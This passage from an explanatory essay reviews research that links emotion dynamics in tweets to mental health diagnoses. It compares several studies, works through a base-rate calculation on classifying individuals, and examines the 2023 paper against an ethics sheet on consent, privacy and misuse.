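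Results from independent studies are less consistent. For *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics* (2018), Seabrook, Kern and colleagues recruited people through a mood-tracking app and compared their posts with their scores on a depression questionnaire. On Facebook (29 users), more severe depression went with greater instability in negative words, meaning larger jumps from one post to the next, with a correlation of 0.44. On Twitter (49 users), it went with less variability, with a correlation reported as −0.34 in one place and −0.36 in another.

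Those two results concern different measures, so they do not directly contradict each other. The correlation was 0.20 for variability on Facebook and −0.20 for instability on Twitter, and neither was significant. The opposite signs could be due to chance, since there were so few people, who contributed about 19 posts each on Facebook and 27 on Twitter. The Twitter result is harder to reconcile with the 2023 study, which found more variability in depression. However, Seabrook and colleagues measured symptom severity and scored positive and negative words separately, whereas the 2023 study compared people with and without a disclosed diagnosis on a single scale from negative to positive. Teodorescu and colleagues also cite the 2018 study as evidence of lower valence in depression, although it found no significant link between depression and the average use of positive or negative words on either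 platform.

Rutter, ten Thij and colleagues (2024), in *Negative affect variability differs between anxiety and depression on social media*, studied 1,853 Twitter users, 957 who disclosed a depressive disorder and 896 who disclosed an anxiety disorder. They tested a theory that people with anxiety keep themselves worried to avoid the shock of a sudden drop in mood, which should make their negative emotion steadier. Negative emotion was steadier in the anxiety group than in the depression group by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25). This difference accounts for about 1.5 percent of the variation, which is within the range of the small effects in the 2023 study. Rutter and colleagues had no group without a diagnosis, so their result cannot confirm or contradict the 2023 study's comparison with controls.

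The higher average may be a simpler explanation for part of the greater variability in negative scores. These scores ran from 0 to 1 and averaged only 0.089 in the depression group and 0.083 in the anxiety group. When most scores are near zero, a person who posts a few more negative tweets will have both a higher average and a wider spread.

The best information about participants' health comes from a British project. In *The dynamics of emotion expression on Twitter and mental health*, Joinson, Davis and Simpson (2024) described linking tweets, with consent, to questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being from a long-running study of families. They scored a year of each person's tweets with three programs. The results for 230 adults appeared in *Dynamics of Emotion Expression in Tweets Are Associated With Depression and Anxiety* (2026). People whose tweets were more positive and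 less negative had fewer symptoms of anxiety, and so did people whose positive emotion varied more. There was much less evidence that variability in negative emotion, or instability in any emotion, was related to mental health.

The British result looks like the reverse of the 2023 finding, but the measures are too different for the two to contradict each other directly. A single valence scale combines positive and negative swings, and the 2023 study had dropped its anxiety group. The British result does undermine any general rule that more variable emotion in tweets is a sign of poor mental health.

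### Whether change adds anything to the average

Teodorescu and colleagues tested their measures one at a time, so they did not establish whether variability carries information about a diagnosis that average emotion does not. When emotion is measured by questionnaire, variability usually adds little to the average. Dejonckheere and colleagues tried to predict people's symptoms from 16 measures of emotion. Average positive and negative emotion alone predicted 22 percent of the variation in depressive symptoms. Adding the standard deviations gave 21 percent, and making all 16 measures available gave 20, because the extra measures mostly added noise. For symptoms of borderline personality disorder, however, adding the standard deviations raised the figure from 21 to 28 percent, though the more complicated measures again added nothing.

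The order of importance is different in the tweets. The effect size for valence variability is nearly five times that for average valence, and the bipolar, depression and OCD groups had higher variability without a significantly lower average. A lower average is therefore unlikely to explain the variability in those groups. One possible explanation is that people control the overall tone of their public posts more easily than its ups and downs. Another is that the variability comes from switching between subjects, which would make it a weaker measure of emotion. The rise and recovery rates have very small effects and increase with variability, and the questionnaire evidence gives little reason to expect them to add much, although the 16 measures did not include rates of this kind.

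Brindle, Bonanno and colleagues (2026) provide only indirect evidence in *Language Markers of Emotion Flexibility Predict Depression and Anxiety Treatment Outcomes*. They used a language model to score seven emotions in the messages that 12,043 patients sent their therapists over twelve weeks, then used a clustering program to sort the patients into two groups by how their emotions changed. In one group, sadness and fear tended to set off other emotions. Patients in that group had slightly higher odds of their depression getting worse (an odds ratio of 1.13) and lower odds of a clear improvement (0.87).

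All the patients had a diagnosis, so the study cannot show whether emotional change distinguishes people with a condition from people without one. It also does not separate emotional change from average emotion. The group that did worse began with more anger in its messages (0.10 compared with 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1) and less joy. Brindle and colleagues do not report how well those levels alone predicted the outcome.

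## What may be said about one person

Teodorescu and colleagues end their paper with an Ethics Statement that limits what readers should conclude from the group differences. It contains three caveats.

- The study concerns the emotions that people convey in language. Readers should not treat it as a way of detecting what people feel.
- A single utterance is not enough to establish anyone's emotional state at that moment. The emotion in it may belong to the speaker, the listener or someone the speaker mentions. Even a reader who knows the context can easily be wrong.
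- The conclusions come from trends across large populations. They do not apply to specific individuals.

A single tweet may not show what its writer feels. In "My sister is furious with me", the fury is the sister's, and the writer may be amused or frightened. One such tweet hardly matters in an average of about 2,000, but collecting more tweets does much less to justify conclusions about an individual. Even if each person's average were measured perfectly, the averages of people with and without a diagnosis would overlap a great deal, because people write differently for many reasons besides their health.

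### From a group difference to one user

A rough calculation shows how large the overlap is. It is only an illustration, and it does not come from the 2023 paper. The study's largest effect size was 0.0331, for valence variability. Suppose that this figure described just two groups of equal size, one with a condition and one without, and that scores in both followed a normal distribution with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, would be:

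d = 2√(ω² / (1 − ω²)) = 2√(0.0331 / 0.9669) ≈ 0.37

A randomly chosen person with the condition would then score higher than a randomly chosen person without it about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Suppose someone uses the score to test 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the condition, and sets the cut-off so that it flags 10 percent of those without it. The cut-off is then 1.28 standard deviations above the average for people without the condition, and so 0.91 above the average for people with it. About 18 percent of those with the condition score above the cut-off.

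| | With the condition | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 90 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 82 | 810 | 892 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test misses 82 of the 100 people with the condition, and only about 17 percent of the people it flags have it. A stricter cut-off helps little. If the test flagged 1 percent of the people without the condition, it would find about one in 40 of those with it, and 22 percent of the people flagged would have it.

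How often a test is right about the people it flags depends on how common the condition is among those tested. In the 2023 sample, 71 percent of users had disclosed a diagnosis, and at that proportion the original cut-off would be right about roughly 82 percent of the people it flagged. A test can look accurate in a research dataset and still be wrong about most of the people it flags in the general population, where the condition is less common.

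The assumptions are crude, because the published effect size covers eight groups of very different sizes and unequal spread. Combining several measures could also improve the test. If all twelve measures were independent and each separated the groups by 0.37 standard deviations, the combined distance would be 0.37 × √12, or about 1.28. The test would then find half of the people with the condition, but only 36 percent of those it flagged would have it. Even this scenario is very generous, because the real measures overlap and most have smaller effects. A program that used other features of the tweets might do better, but the 2023 results are not evidence that it would.

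### Comparing the paper with the ethics sheet

The Ethics Statement refers readers to the 2022 ethics sheet. Mohammad calls the sheet one perspective among many and says its recommendations do not suit every context, so departing from it is not automatically a fault. Eight of its fifty considerations are especially relevant.

| Consideration | What Mohammad recommends | The 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
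| 1. Emotion task and framing | Do not claim to determine a person's emotional state from their words | Follows, with lapses in wording |
| 4. Wellness and emotion | Use the technology only to assist clinicians, who also have other information | Follows in the conclusion, but the abstract omits the condition |
| 5. Aggregate level vs. individual level | Recognise that predictions about individuals are less reliable and raise greater ethical concerns | Follows |
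| 9. Applications, dual use, misuse | Consider how others could abuse the technology | Does not discuss |
| 28. Individual emotion dynamics | Obtain "meaningful consent" before using a person's emotional patterns | Does not discuss |
| 42. Privacy and personal control | Let people choose whether anyone infers their emotions | Does not discuss |
| 43. Group privacy | Protect groups as well as individuals | Does not discuss |
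| 47. Disaggregation | Test findings separately in the relevant social groups | Follows in part |

The study's lapses under consideration 1 are small. Its first research question is whether the "average emotional state" differs between groups, although the scores describe only words. In the sheet, Mohammad answers "No" when asked whether machines can ever infer a person's true emotional state, but accepts that trends in a large amount of text can be one source of evidence about emotional states, provided that researchers make cautious claims and involve experts in health and psychology. The 2023 study fits that description reasonably well.

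Mohammad points out that a system making predictions about one person often has little relevant information about that person and relies on data about groups instead. It may then attribute the majority's habits to someone who does not share them. The 90 people in the calculation who are flagged without having the condition are examples of such errors. Teodorescu and colleagues avoid the problem by never classifying individual users.

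Their check on likes does little to satisfy consideration 47, because it does not show whether the results hold for both women and men, or for different ages. A fuller check was difficult because the dataset's creators did not list age or gender among the information they collected. Under consideration 50, Mohammad warns that guessing gender from names or writing style can misgender people and reinforce stereotypes. Asking people is safer but requires contact with them.

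### Misuse and group privacy

Consideration 9 gives an example very close to the 2023 study. An insurer analyses someone's social media posts, decides the person probably has a mental health condition, and raises the premium. Mohammad calls this inappropriate whether or not the insurer is right about the condition.

The Ethics Statement limits the researchers' own conclusions but does not address how others might use the measures. The word list, the software for computing the measures, and the researchers' code for preparing the data are all publicly available, so anyone with a person's tweets could calculate that person's scores.

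The danger remains even if accuracy is poor, because an insurer can profit by sorting customers into groups with different average costs, without knowing which customers are ill. In the calculation above, 17 percent of the flagged people have the condition, compared with 9 percent of the others. That difference might make it profitable to charge the flagged people a higher premium, even though five out of six of them would not have the condition.

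The insurer in this case relies on a conclusion about a group, so a rule that allows only aggregate conclusions would not prevent this. Mohammad addresses this gap in Consideration 43, where he quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who compares people to sardines and argues that the shoal needs protection because the net is there to catch the shoal. A published finding about people with ADHD could affect how an employer treats anyone who discloses ADHD, including people who have never used Twitter.

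### Consent

Suhavi and colleagues collected the Twitter dataset without contacting the users. They acknowledged that analysing posts for signs of mental illness raises privacy concerns, but argued that the posts were public and that users accept research as an expected use of their data when they agree to Twitter's terms.

They removed profile names and links to profiles. But the information they list for each user includes the full text and unique number of every tweet, the profile description and a link to the profile picture. As long as a tweet remains public, its number can lead back to the account that posted it. The paper describes a data usage agreement to protect users' privacy, but the page where Suhavi and colleagues host the dataset labels it "Open" and offers 22.8 gigabytes of files for download.

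In consideration 42, Mohammad adopts the privacy expert Ann Cavoukian's view that privacy is about choice, not secrecy. People who tweet about a diagnosis have chosen to tell whoever reads the tweet, but it isn't clear that they have also chosen to let researchers score four years of their posts for emotion. Accepting a platform's terms is weak evidence that they have. If they later delete the tweet, researchers may still have a copy.

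The 2023 study can still be reasonably defended. Mohammad asks for consent "as appropriate for the context", not in every study. Consideration 28 is mainly about systems that use a person's past emotional patterns to interpret that person's new posts, and the harshest criticism in consideration 42 is of continuous, mass collection of emotional information. A single study that reports only group averages is much less intrusive. But Teodorescu and colleagues do not make this case, and their paper mentions neither consent nor an ethics review.

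Other researchers using public data have said more about ethics. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) analysed tweets by people who reported having ADHD or autism. The researchers state that they obtained ethical approval, agreed to each dataset's terms and reported only aggregate results. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) calls for participatory research, in which the people affected help design the work.

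Some studies that linked tweets to questionnaires show how consent can work in practice. Seabrook and colleagues asked participants for consent to join the study and then separately for access to Facebook or Twitter. Their app counted emotion words on the participant's own phone, uploaded only the summaries and then deleted the text from its memory. *Active night-time tweeting is associated with meaningfully lower mental wellbeing*, which drew on the same British family study as Joinson and colleagues, describes similar precautions for 623 participants who agreed to have their Twitter accounts linked. Before researchers received the data, the project removed the tweets' text and replaced exact posting times with one-hour windows.

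Asking for consent and deleting the text both limit the research. Only 223 of the 1,518 people who downloaded Seabrook's app (15 percent) gave access to their social media, and they may differ from those who did not. Once the text is deleted, researchers cannot later check whether a low score reflects mood or subject matter.

The research may still be possible with participants' consent. On the same assumptions as before, a realistic study of about 115 people with a condition and 115 without it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 standard deviations. The differences in average valence are much smaller, and detecting them would take nearly 600 people in each group.

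### The hope of helping with diagnosis

The abstract of the 2023 paper presents the measures as markers that can aid in the "diagnosis, and management of mental health disorders", and the introduction adds early detection. These proposed uses are hard to reconcile with the third caveat, because a diagnosis is always a conclusion about one person.

The most favourable reading comes from the paper's conclusion, where Teodorescu and colleagues call the measures "supporting indicators (in addition to other assessments)" for clinicians. On this reading, the researchers draw no conclusions about individuals, and a clinician who does so would use the tweets as one piece of information among many. The ethics sheet allows this. Under consideration 4, Mohammad notes that clinicians can benefit from a detailed history of a patient's emotions and that people are bad at remembering how they felt over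 the past month. Software could help fill in that history while the clinician makes the decision.

This reading removes the contradiction, but the measures would still contribute little to a diagnosis. Suppose a clinician thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a patient has a condition. If the test in the calculation flags the patient, the probability rises to 64 percent, and if it does not, the probability falls to 48 percent. These figures assume that the tweets add to what the clinician has already learned from talking to the patient. The clinician may also need to decide which condition the patient has, and the measures would probably be of little help because the seven groups in the study mostly differed from the controls in the same way.

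Early detection is the least plausible of the three uses. It means looking for a condition in people whom no clinician has yet assessed. False alarms are most likely to outnumber correct ones when, as here, most of the people do not have the condition.

Managing a diagnosed condition is a more promising use. A diagnosed patient could agree to share posts, and the clinician could compare them with that patient's usual pattern instead of with other people's posts. This avoids much of the problem of overlap between groups, and it fits both consideration 4 and the consent that Mohammad asks for in consideration 28. But the 2023 study did not test this use, and its pooled scores do not show whether a person's emotion words change as their health improves or worsens.

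Some of the paper's wording also goes beyond its evidence. After replicating three of the Twitter differences on Reddit, Teodorescu and colleagues call these markers "strong indicators for depression", although the Twitter effects were small by the paper's own scale. Joinson and colleagues are more careful, writing that measures developed from tweets "could one day" supplement clinical assessments.

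### How the wording changed in later work

The limits are much clearer in the 2024 study of emotion granularity. Its subtitle is "An Aggregate-Level Indicator of Mental Health", while the 2023 paper's subtitle called the measures "Linguistic Biosocial Markers". The 2024 abstract promises a better understanding of mental health conditions and does not mention diagnosis.

In their Ethics Statement, Vishnubhotla and colleagues call such measures "aggregate-level indicators, rather than biomarkers for individuals" and say that they did not try to predict any user's condition at any stage. They also say, as the 2023 statement does not, that the measures should not be used alone even as evidence about a population. For example, a health agency that saw emotion granularity fall in a city's tweets would need other data and expert advice before concluding that depression was rising.

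This wording mostly resolves the tension with the hope of aiding diagnosis. But the 2024 Ethics Statement does not discuss consent or misuse either, and the study used the same Twitter dataset.

In *When are We Worried?*, Mohammad (2026) applied a similar approach to anxiety. He scored tweets from the United States and Canada using a list of about 44,500 English words, some of which people associate with anxiety or calmness. Each score was the percentage of anxiety words minus the percentage of calmness words. Scores were highest at 8 a.m. (−13.5), lowest around noon (−17.4), and slightly higher on Wednesdays than at weekends.

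Mohammad states that the study makes no inferences about any individual's mental state or possible anxiety disorder. The results are all averages over large numbers of tweets.

It distinguishes less carefully between words and feelings. Mohammad acknowledges that posts may not always reflect how people feel, but the abstract says that the trends show "when we are anxious", and the results section concludes that the anxiety conveyed in posts reflects "our levels of anxiety". The study did not measure how anxious any of the users felt. It supports that conclusion with earlier research in which people reported more anxiety soon after waking, a pattern that resembles the morning peak in the tweets.

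The resemblance is suggestive, but the tweets could follow the same pattern for other reasons. Different people may post at 8 a.m. than at noon, and they may be reacting to the morning's news. The finding that tweets about the future are the calmest has a similar weakness, because Mohammad identified those tweets partly by words such as "hope", which may themselves count as calm.
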